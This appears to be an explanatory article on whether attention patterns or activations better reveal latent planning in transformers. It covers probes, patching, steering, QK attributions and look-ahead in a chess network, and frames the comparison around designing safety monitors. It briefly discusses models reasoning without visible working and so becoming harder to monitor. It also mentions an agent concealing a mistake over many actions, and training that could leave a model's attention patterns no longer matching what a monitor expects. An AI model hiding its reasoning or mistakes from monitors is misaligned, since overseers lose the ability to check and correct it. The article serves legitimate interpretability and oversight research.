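# Attention patterns or activations: which better reveals planning inside a neural network

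## What is being watched, and what counts as planning

Almost every large language model in use is a transformer, a neural network that processes a sequence of items, usually pieces of text. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling step picks one, and the computation runs again with that token added to the text. This procedure does not require the network to determine how a sentence will end before starting it. Yet models write couplets that rhyme and programs that run, and researchers have been trying to find out whether a network sometimes selects a later word or move first and then chooses earlier ones that lead to it.

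Anyone with a copy of the model can record every number it computes, and so can look for a plan inside the network as well as in its output. Researchers have mainly used recordings of attention patterns and activations. An attention pattern is a table of how heavily each position in the text draws on each other position. Activations are the vectors of numbers the network computes at each position. A plan might show up in both recordings or in only one, and a safety team that wants to watch a model while it runs has to decide which to collect.

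Until recently such a team could rely on the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that in a transformer any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through that text, which serves as working memory. Models can now do more reasoning before they reach that point. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes; the limit for earlier models was about 6. In the technical report behind the findings, *Evidence & Trends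 in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

### One token on its way through a layer

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded whether the next word was "a" or "an". The right choice depends on "accountant", a word the model has not yet written. The last token of the prompt ("is") is convenient to follow.

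The network starts by looking up a vector for "is", the token's embedding. This vector is the first state of the residual stream at that position, and every layer adds something to it. In the model used in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range from hundreds of entries in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each position has its own residual stream, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the whole network as parallel streams with information passing between them.

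A layer makes two additions to each stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the update rule in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) comes to this:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Several heads working in parallel produce the attention output. At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three short vectors, a query, a key and a value, often 64 or 128 entries long. To update "is", the head takes the dot product of the query at "is" with the key at every position up to and including "is", and turns those scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then uses the weights to mix the value vectors: rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j. For example, if the weights were 0.6 on "records", 0.3 on "financial"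 and 0.1 on everything else combined, the mixture would be 0.6 times the value vector from "records", plus 0.3 times the one from "financial", plus a small contribution from the rest. A last matrix brings the result back to full width, and the head adds it to the stream.

Elhage and colleagues describe moving information from one position to another as the fundamental action of an attention head. In a language model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the final position has access to the whole prompt.

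The MLP then processes the stream at "is". It is a two-layer feed-forward network, typically with four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes that it processes each position independently. Heads can bring material from "handles", "financial" and "records" to "is". An MLP can then combine that material into something that stands for "accountant", and Hanna and Ameisen looked for the word in the MLPs. After the final layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. If the model has worked correctly, "an" scores higher than "a".

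### What goes into each recording

For one head and a text of n tokens, the attention pattern is an n-by-n table. The row for "is" holds the weights that "is" gives to every position. Each row sums to one, and the weights on later positions are zero. A width of 4,096 divides into 32 heads of 128 entries in each layer, so a model with 32 layers produces 1,024 tables for every text.

"Activations" covers the residual stream at each position and layer, the vectors that the MLPs compute, and the outputs of the attention heads. Attention weights are also activations in a loose sense, since the network computes them as it runs, but comparing the two requires keeping them separate.

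An attention head contributes to both recordings. Its attention weights belong to the attention pattern, and the vector it adds to the residual stream belongs to the activations. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head moves information from is separable from what it reads there and how it writes that information at the destination. A weight of 0.6 on "records" doesn't show whether the head copied the word's meaning, its grammatical number or its place in the sentence. The stream at "is" contains the sum of everything that has arrived there, but doesn't show where each part came from. The two recordings are also not independent. Every head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, so a change to the activations in an early layer can alter the attention patterns in all later layers.

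### Tools for reading and for intervening

The simplest instrument is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's recorded activations without changing the network. Logistic regression is enough for a yes-or-no property. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses P(y = 1 | x) = σ(x·w), which multiplies each entry of the activation vector x by a learned weight, adds the products, and converts the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function σ. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained a probe with one output for every token in the vocabulary. They gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and let them write the second. They trained the probe on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line from activations at the end of the first, then tested it on another 200.

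Sparse dictionary methods don't need a target chosen in advance, whereas a probe finds only what it was trained to find. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so these methods re-express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from thousands. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) used about 16,000 directions per layer for Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. A direction that stands for one recognisable concept is called a feature. Researchers choose a label for it, such as "accountant", by judging the texts on which it is most active and the vocabulary items it makes more or less likely.

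A transcoder applies the same idea to the computation inside an MLP. Researchers train it to predict the MLP's output from its input h, using a long vector z = f(Wh + b) whose entries are nearly all zero. Each nonzero entry is an active feature, and a second matrix maps z to an approximation of the MLP's output. A cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers instead of one. With a transcoder for every MLP, Hanna and Ameisen could draw feature circuits, which are graphs of how much each feature directly increases each later feature and, in the end, the output. The numbers on such a graph are exact only if one holds the attention patterns fixed at their values from the run. The graph can therefore show that "accountant" raises "an", but not why any head attended where it did.

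Activation patching takes three runs. In Ma and Rui's experiments, the model first processes a line ending in a word such as "fright", then a line with a different rhyme, and the researchers store its activations. In the third run, the model processes the first line again, but the researchers replace the activations at one position and layer with those from the other line and let the model continue. If the model now tends to complete the couplet with the other line's rhyme, the later computation depended on something at that position and layer.

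Unlike patching, which swaps a value, ablation removes it. Researchers set a head's output, a feature or a single attention weight to zero and measure the effect. When Hanna and Ameisen zeroed the features for words like "accountant", the probability of "an" fell. But zeroing can put the network into a state that never arises in ordinary use, and the network may then fail for reasons that have little to do with what the missing piece does.

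Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. To steer towards rhymes with "pain" and away from rhymes with "sick", for example, *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average activation over lines that rhyme with "sick" from the average over lines that rhyme with "pain". It then multiplies the difference by 1.5 and adds it to the residual stream at a single token. In one example, Google's Gemma2 9B follows a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight" rhymes, it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering sometimes produces nonsense, and Nainani and colleagues do not count these cases as evidence of planning.

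### Forward and backward planning

In the line about soaring, both the last word and the words leading up to it changed. Hanna and Ameisen require both effects for latent planning, which is planning the model does without writing the plan down. Their first condition, forward planning, is that the model has a representation of a token or concept that causes it to output that token or concept at least two positions later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to write a preceding context that the token fits.

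The sentence about financial records can meet both conditions at the shortest distance the definition allows. A representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "accountant" two tokens later, and it also causes the model to choose "an" before it instead of the much more common "a". "The capital of Texas is Austin" can involve forward planning without backward planning. A network may well represent "Austin" by the time it has processed "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing, which meets the condition for forward planning. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so the representation does not affect the step in between and there is no backward planning.

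A model can print 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on without planning. A probe on its activations could probably predict the number five steps ahead, because that number follows from the current one by simple arithmetic, but the model only needs to add two each time. Hanna and Ameisen use this example to criticize earlier studies that decoded future text from activations and treated successful decoding as proof of planning.

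Maar and colleagues use the same two terms, but they define forward planning only as creating a representation that encodes properties of a later goal word. They consider causation when they ask whether the planning is "successful", which also requires that the intermediate words make the goal word more likely. They test this requirement by removing the last word of the second line, hiding the first line, and having the model fill in the blank. If the model produces the intended rhyme more often than chance, the words before it made that rhyme more likely.

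Nainani and colleagues look for a feature that promotes the future token. Suppressing that feature must change the next token, change at least one token between the next token and the future one, and remove the future token from the output. If a feature has an effect only just before the word is due, they call this improvisation. An improvising model picks "rabbit" or "habit" only when it reaches the end of the line. They also exclude all cases where the future token already appears in the prompt, since the model might be copying it.

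The same behaviour can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppressing a feature might change the middle of a line without making it fit the new ending any better. That would count as planning under the test used by Nainani and colleagues, but not under that of Hanna and Ameisen, who saw something similar when they steered Qwen-3's couplets. Maar and colleagues report planning in models with one billion parameters or more, while Hanna and Ameisen find little of it in couplets at fourteen billion. Part of this difference is probably due to how each team defined planning. The stricter definition is safer for comparing attention patterns with activations, because a correlation with future text is not enough to meet it.

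### Beyond the planned word

All these definitions deal with a single word or sound, usually a few tokens ahead, but in ordinary speech planning covers much more. A chess player is looking ahead when she sees that a sacrifice forces a recapture, that the recapture allows mate, and chooses the sacrifice because of the mate. She is searching if she also follows two quieter moves for some distance and compares where they lead. A network that searches must likewise keep the alternatives separate and rate them against each other. Pursuing a goal over many actions may involve neither look-ahead nor search. An agent could work for hours to conceal a mistake without computing any sequence of actions in advance, as long as the same goal keeps guiding its choices as circumstances change.

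The experiments cover this range unevenly. Most of the work on language models tests planned words, such as a rhyme, an article or a token of code. The main evidence for look-ahead along one line of moves comes from a chess-playing network. Researchers test for search in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and in mazes, where they can check whether a network represents more than one route.

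Goals that persist over many actions matter most for safety, but researchers have the least evidence of them from inside the network. Hanna and Ameisen point out that one reason is that a hidden goal may never produce a single revealing token from which to trace the computation backwards. Researchers would have to start from something broader, such as the model refusing a request or making a certain suggestion, and few have tried.

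### Encoded and used

A recording encodes information if someone can decode the information from it, and the network uses that information if later computation depends on it. Ma and Rui have a term for each. A position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word there substantially better than at other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its activations with those from a run with a different rhyme switches the output to that rhyme.

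A model can easily encode information that it never uses. Suppose that a head at the line break attends strongly to "fright", the last word of the first line. The activations at the line break will then contain some information about the "-ight" sound, and a probe will find it even if no later position uses it. When the model needs the rhyme, it can attend to "fright" directly instead. Ma and Rui raise this possibility about their own probe results. They add that a flexible enough probe can memorise its training labels, and that an unbalanced set of couplets can inflate its accuracy.

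Interventions provide stronger evidence, but they can also mislead. Overwriting the activations at "fright" in the first layers amounts to changing the word in the prompt, so the rhyme changes too. This shows that the network used the word, but not that it planned the rhyme. Patching provides evidence about planning at positions the rhyme could only have reached through some computation, such as the line break.

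A monitor is a detector that runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. It could use an encoded signal that reliably accompanied a plan, even if the network never used that signal. But nothing would then tie the signal to the network's behaviour. If the network acts on another copy of the information, the signal can stop matching the behaviour in situations that the monitor's training examples did not include.

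## What an attention weight can and cannot show

### From two residual streams to one weight

An attention weight starts from the dot product of a query at one position and a key at another. Written out with the residual streams xᵢ and xⱼ and the head's query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, and divided by a constant, this is the attention score:

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and W_QK is the product W_QᵀW_K. The division stops the scores from growing with d. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that very large scores would make the gradients too small for the network to learn from. Elhage and colleagues prefer the merged form on the right because it uses a single matrix per head, which pairs directions in one stream with directions in the other.

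The attention score is bilinear, which means it is a linear function of either position's residual stream when the other is fixed. Each term multiplies a signal at position i by one at position j, so a strong signal at one position adds nothing to the score unless the head's matrix pairs it with a signal at the other.

The softmax function then turns the scores in each row into weights:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ), with k running over every position up to i

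Everything on the right-hand side comes from the residual streams and from matrices that stay the same for every text. (Many current models also rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position, but the positions are known.) So anyone who has recorded the streams entering a layer, at all positions, can recompute every attention pattern in that layer. The streams can't be recovered from the patterns, because each head compares the streams along at most d directions out of several thousand, and softmax discards the overall level of the scores, so adding 10 to every score in a row doesn't change the weights.

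Activations therefore contain more information than attention patterns, as long as they are recorded everywhere in the network. But a detector is usually small, such as a linear probe at one position, and may be unable to extract information that is present, so the better recording in practice is the one that is easier to read.

### A comparison that neither token contains

Suppose an attention head compares a query token with an earlier key token, and each carries the value +1 or −1. All four combinations are equally common. The head's score is 3 times the product of the two values. A neutral token at the start of the text always has a score of 0, and the query's own position gets too little weight to matter. When the values match, the weight on the key is e³ / (e³ + 1), or about 0.95.

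| Query | Key | Score | Weight on the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| −1 | −1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| +1 | −1 | −3 | 0.05 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 | 0.05 |

A threshold on this one weight separates matches from mismatches perfectly. A linear probe on the query token alone stays at chance, because a query of +1 belongs to a match exactly half the time, and the same is true of a probe on the key token. Even a linear probe that reads both tokens gets at most three of the four combinations right, since no straight line separates (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) from the other two. The activations contain the answer, but only a probe that can multiply one position by the other can extract it. The probe that researchers built for a chess network has this form.

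The advantage may not last beyond the head, which uses its weights to add a mixture of value vectors to the stream at the query token. If the key's value vector is always the same vector v, and the neutral token's is zero, the stream gains 0.95v on a match and 0.05v on a mismatch, so a linear probe at that position alone can now distinguish the two. If the key's value vector instead carries the key's sign, the head adds +0.95v or −0.95v on a match and +0.05v or −0.05v on a mismatch. A linear probe then still fails until a later MLP converts the size of that coefficient into a separate direction.

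Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found heads that make comparisons like this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to answer yes or no to statements that a banana is yellow or that it is red. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they did not. When the researchers steered the query side of these heads from yellow towards red, the first group stopped attending, the second group started, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved similarly for "18+5=23". The researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and then check the stated colour against it, but saw no clear evidence of that.

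So the model used the comparison, which took place inside the attention score. The heads then wrote the result to the residual stream as features that the researchers labelled "plausible properties of things" and "discordant statements", and a probe could have read either one at the next layer. A model that plans a rhyme may need similar comparisons, for example between a candidate word and a sound stored earlier in the text. Attention weights would show the result first, but probably only a layer or so before the residual stream.

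*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents an interactive tool for studying attention heads, provides a cleaner case. The researchers wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities belong to a country when one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, one head in Haiku attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The vectors for a country and its cities point in somewhat similar directions in the residual stream (average cosine similarity +0.17), but in opposing directions after the head's query and key matrices are applied (−0.47). On ordinary text, however, the same head was much harder to interpret, and many of its strongest examples did not fit the pattern at all.

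### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention weight can be the same whichever word a model has planned. Suppose that a line break holds a planned rhyme word, "rabbit" in one run and "habit" in another, and that a later head puts a weight of 0.9 on the line break both times. The head adds 0.9 W_OV x to the later position, where x is the residual stream at the line break and W_OV is the product of the head's value and output matrices. The outputs differ because x differs, but the attention patterns will be identical whenever the difference between "rabbit" and "habit" lies in directions that affect W_OV x and not the attention scores, which the head computes with W_QK. A detector that reads only attention patterns could find that the model repeatedly attends to the line break, which might be useful, but it could not identify the planned word.

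The equations separate where an attention head attends from what it moves, but training may tie the two together. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared sparse features trained to capture both what moves and how it moves with features trained without regard to movement. The joint features were easier to interpret and, in most settings, reconstructed the layer better. From these preliminary results, they concluded that the two are probably coupled. If so, an attention pattern will often hint at the content being moved.

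A strong weight on a token may also have little to do with the token itself. In a text about a trip to Zambia that Luger and colleagues examined, the head that separates countries from foreign cities put a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. It did so because an earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The weight dropped to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and its median was 0.27 with the other African countries. The word "a" doesn't explain the weight, but the activations at "a" contain the Zambian features. A plan stored at a comma or a line break would look just as meaningless in an attention pattern.

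A head can also attend for different reasons at different times. Luger and colleagues describe a head known for helping Haiku keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", because the model splits each into two tokens. One can tell these three jobs apart from the tokens alone, but they found that this is often impossible for heads in the middle layers.

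A head can give a token a large attention weight and copy nothing from it. Each row of weights sums to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no key matches. In many models, most of it goes to the first token or to punctuation, and researchers call such a position an attention sink. The neutral token in the worked example is an attention sink, since it receives 0.95 of the weight on a mismatch although its value vector is zero.

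*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that attention weights leave out the length of the vectors they multiply. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.95 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.095, while a key with a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 10 contributes 0.5, over five times as much. The usual remedy is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector that the head copies. This is sensible, but the lengths come from the activations, so the corrected measure no longer relies on attention alone.

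### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers argued publicly about this in 2019, mostly over LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and carries a running state. The models they argued about had a single attention layer on top, which weighted the state at each word before the model classified the text. People often coloured the words by their weights and presented the result as the reason for the model's decision.

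Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the weights explained a decision, they should agree with other measures of which words mattered, and changing them should change the decision. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if a word's input changed slightly. The agreement was weak, averaging 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. In one negative review, the model had attended mainly to "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling that review's weights typically moved the output by 0.006.

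They also tried a simpler encoder that processes every word separately, and agreement with gradients rose to around 0.65 or more. Their explanation is that an LSTM's state at "waste" may already contain information from any other word in the review, so the weight on that state is not really a weight on "waste", which is the same problem as with the Zambian "a". I think this part of the paper carries over best to transformers, where dozens of layers mix information between positions.

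Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, one text at a time, without changing the part of the network that computes them. No trained model had produced those patterns. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. They found such models, though the patterns were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. To test whether the weights picked out useful words, they then passed them to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights on every word, and 0.700 with the weights from the model trained to differ. The gap was absent on one of the four datasets, a set of hospital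 records about anaemia. They also showed that some of the original tests could not have settled much. On one news dataset, for example, forcing all the weights to be equal lowered the classifier's F1 score by 0.004.

Both papers make weaker claims than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that a decision may have several adequate explanations, and that the attention layer might rarely produce the weights they had constructed. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that anyone looking for the one true explanation of a decision should be wary of attention. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the weights in trained classifiers and found that higher weights tended to have larger effects on the prediction, but with many exceptions.

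The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter matters more for a monitor, because a monitor reads the patterns that a trained model does produce, and it doesn't matter whether other patterns could have led to the same output. The criticism by Jain and Wallace applies to the claim that a model planned a word because a head attended to a certain place. Supporting that claim takes an intervention. The trained adversaries also suggest that penalising a suspicious attention pattern during training might produce a model that behaves as before but attends differently.

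### Explaining a score feature by feature

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use the name "attribution graphs" in *Circuit Tracing* for feature graphs of the kind described earlier, which are computed with the attention patterns held fixed. Elhage and colleagues had introduced this method as a thought experiment in which one runs the model twice, recording the patterns on the first run and imposing them on the second. With the patterns fixed and transcoders in place of the MLPs, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so one can trace an output back through the network by adding up those contributions.

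For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B". Their graph correctly traces the answer to features at the "B" option, but it leaves out the interesting step, in which the model chose that option over the others by attending to it. They write that in many cases of this kind their graphs are "essentially useless".

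Kamath and colleagues fill the gap with what they call QK attributions. They begin by training a sparse autoencoder, another sparse dictionary method, on the residual stream at each layer. It rewrites the stream at the query position as a sum of features fₘ with strengths aₘ, and the stream at the key position as a sum of features gₙ with strengths bₙ. Each sum also has a constant bias and an error, which is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Because the score is bilinear, one can substitute both sums and multiply out. Leaving aside the constant √d:

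sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (fₘᵀ W_QK gₙ) + terms that involve a bias or an error

Each term belongs to one pair of features. If a query feature has strength 2, a key feature has strength 1.5, and the head's matrix gives the pair 0.8, that pair adds 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the score. The terms sum exactly to the score, so the researchers can rank them by size and start with the largest. They need the ranking because a hundred active features at each position produce 10,000 pairs for a single score in a single head.

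A high score is of little interest if the head then copies nothing relevant, so the next step is to work out how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph. For a source feature with strength aₛ and direction vₛ, and a target feature one layer later with strength aₜ and direction vₜ, the contribution of a head is:

aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ W_OV vₛ) × the attention weight from the target's position to the source's

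The bracket measures how well the head's value and output matrices turn the source direction into the target direction. A head gets a large share only if it attends to the right position and copies the right information from it. Kamath and colleagues restrict these edges to adjacent layers because the number of chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. With this restriction, contributions no longer add neatly through the MLPs, so some may hold only for the prompt being studied.

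For the World War II question, a fairly small group of heads carried the edges from option B to the answer. The important key-side feature represented "correct answer" and was active on the tokens of the 1945 option. Luger and colleagues describe the query-side feature as one for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The query-side bias also contributed, which suggests that these heads always attend to correct answers to some degree, and more strongly when a question calls for one. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to option A or C, and the model's answer shifted accordingly. The error terms hid the inputs from the question, so it remained unclear how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

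The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* reasonably objects that when the options come before the question, nothing at an option's position can mark it as correct, because that position has no access to the question. Yet some of Meta's Llama 3 models do well in this format too. The largest one tested scored 99% on a set of science questions with the question first and 92% with the options first. Nearly the same heads contributed most to the right answer in both formats, so the author doubts that a "correct answer" feature is the main mechanism in either. However, the test covers only direct contributions to the output, and the same heads could be matching different features in the two formats. QK attributions on prompts with the options first would show whether they are.

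The method can also show that a pattern that looks like rhyme planning has a different function. One head in Haiku attends from "gleam" at the end of a line to the line break after "dream". Luger and colleagues broke down its score and found that it does match sounds, by pairing a feature for the vowel at the end of the current line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. But the head copies the line break, which raises the probability that the line ends here, after the model has already written the rhyme.

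Other groups have pursued the same goal with different methods. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) compares how queries and keys vary together when a chosen feature is present and when it is absent, with everything else held constant. The difference isolates the part of query-key space that the head uses for that feature. Like a probe, this method requires knowing in advance which feature to look for. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers a Fudan University team's graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, which have separate nodes for attention.

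### Competition and compensation between heads and keys

QK attributions break down the attention score, but the model uses the attention weight, which depends on every other score in the row. In the worked example, a score of 3 gives the key a weight of 0.95 against a neutral token at 0. Adding another key with a score of 5 reduces that weight to 0.12, although the first two scores are unchanged. Kamath and colleagues compute attributions for all positions, including negative ones, but they have to search them by hand for the competing keys that mattered. Nearly a year later, Luger and colleagues were still studying one query and one key at a time. They note that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by scoring A higher, and that their method would not reveal it. If a network chose between two candidate continuations by letting them compete for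 a head's attention, researchers would miss that competition.

Heads can also compensate for one another. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku supplies "Sally". Kamath and colleagues prevented this by removing a feature for the names of aunts and uncles from the key side, but they had to remove it in roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending, another in a later layer starts. Consistent with this, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect when they froze the patterns of all the heads they were not steering. So if ablating one head changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the head was doing nothing.

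The work may also be spread over several heads from the start. Jermyn and colleagues found that limiting each sparse feature to one head required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features made less sense. They read this as moderate evidence that single behaviours extend across heads, though Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed case in a real language model. If such cases are common, a monitor that reads a few well-chosen heads could detect only a weak, ambiguous signal in each, even while the model as a whole was attending strongly to its plan.

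## Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search. The network proposes moves, and the search tries them out and follows the replies. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network has to pick a move from one board position in a single pass, so any look-ahead has to happen inside it. A bot that runs a slightly smaller network this way has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

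The network is a transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens. Each square has its own residual stream of 768 entries, which passes through 15 layers with 24 heads each. A head's attention pattern is therefore a 64-by-64 table of weights, and all the heads together produce about 1.5 million weights for a single board. Unlike in a language model, every square can attend to every other square, because the squares have no earlier-to-later order. Leela also computes a term from the whole board and adds it to the query-key product described earlier to get each attention score.

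The network chooses a move by scoring each legal one from the final streams at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands, called the target square. Because the network may therefore store information about its immediate move on that move's squares, Jenner and colleagues tested whether it also stores information about later moves on theirs. They count each player's turn as a move, so the first move is the network's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's follow-up.

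### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Many chess positions require no look-ahead, such as those where a player can take an undefended queen. To find positions that do, Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. They ran a much weaker network on them (390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million) and discarded every puzzle in which it gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%, because there is no reason to expect a network to represent a solution it doesn't find. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the third move didn't depend on an uncertain second one. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

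The researchers also used the weak network to make a corrupted version of each board for activation patching. They generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle, each with one small change: an added pawn, a removed pawn, or another piece moved to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10% while the weak network's log odds for it fell by no more than 0.2. They dropped boards that left the player to move clearly better off, since a new and even better move would explain the drop in Leela's probability. From the rest, they chose the board that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. Patching with this board targets the computations that Leela performs and a simpler player does not.

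All of this makes look-ahead easier to find, and it leaves open how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games.

### From the third move back to the first

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. (For a probability p, the log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) In the early layers, patching the corrupted square had the largest effect, which is unavoidable because the two boards differ only there. In the late layers, patching the first move's target square had the largest effect, which is also unavoidable because the network reads the move from there.

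In between, the target square of the third move stood out. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the strongest of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. This comparison favors the other squares, because it selects the strongest of the 61 after the fact.

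The opponent's reply had no similar effect. One proposed explanation is that removing information about the best reply gives the network no reason to reject the first move, since that move works at least as well against any weaker reply.

They then patched the output of one attention head at a time. L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other head, and its attention pattern suggested why. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights was the one from the first move's target square to the third move's target square. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, though the drop was smaller in most. A drop of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing this one weight did far more damage than zeroing the other 4,095 together. The attention pattern here passes the stricter of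 the two tests introduced earlier, since the network's choice depends on what the weight shows.

Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information from a later move back to an earlier one. They also found heads that seem to compute the consequences of a future move. By inspecting attention patterns on random boards, they found that, of the network's 360 heads, 22 attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. The input helps the network form these patterns because it already encodes which squares a piece could reach from each square.

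If the third move puts a rook on a certain square, the rook heads could pass on what a rook would attack from there. To test this, they zeroed the weights through which other squares attend to the third move's target square, but only in heads that match the moving piece. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact, so that the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or with a random square, had little effect. (This experiment used only puzzles whose best line continues past the third move, where there is something left to work out.)

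The attention patterns of these heads would not help a monitor much. A rook head attends along ranks and files whether or not the network is looking ahead, and Jenner and colleagues think such heads probably serve many simpler purposes too. The researchers found the heads' role in look-ahead only by cutting particular weights and measuring the damage.

### A probe with the shape of an attention head

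The third line of evidence comes from activations. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the third move in two steps. It starts from the first move's target square, t₁, which the network's own output provides, and gives every square y a score as the possible target of the third move. Leaving out a bias term, this is:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁)

Here h_y is the residual stream at square y, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce 768 entries to 32. A softmax over the 64 squares turns the scores into probabilities. The second step uses another pair of matrices and the predicted target square to score each square as the piece's starting point.

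The probe was trained on 70% of the puzzles and tested on the rest. After layer 12, it predicted the third move's target square correctly 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. That is well above the 1 in 64 expected from guessing, probably because the random network's activations still contain scrambled information about the board. The gap between 15% and 92% shows that the probe is mostly using information that Leela learned to compute rather than solving the puzzles itself.

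### One puzzle, read both ways

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with the h-pawn. This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The effect of patching appears first on h6, where the corrupted board differs from the original, then in the middle layers on h4, the target square of the third move, and finally on g6, the target square of the first.

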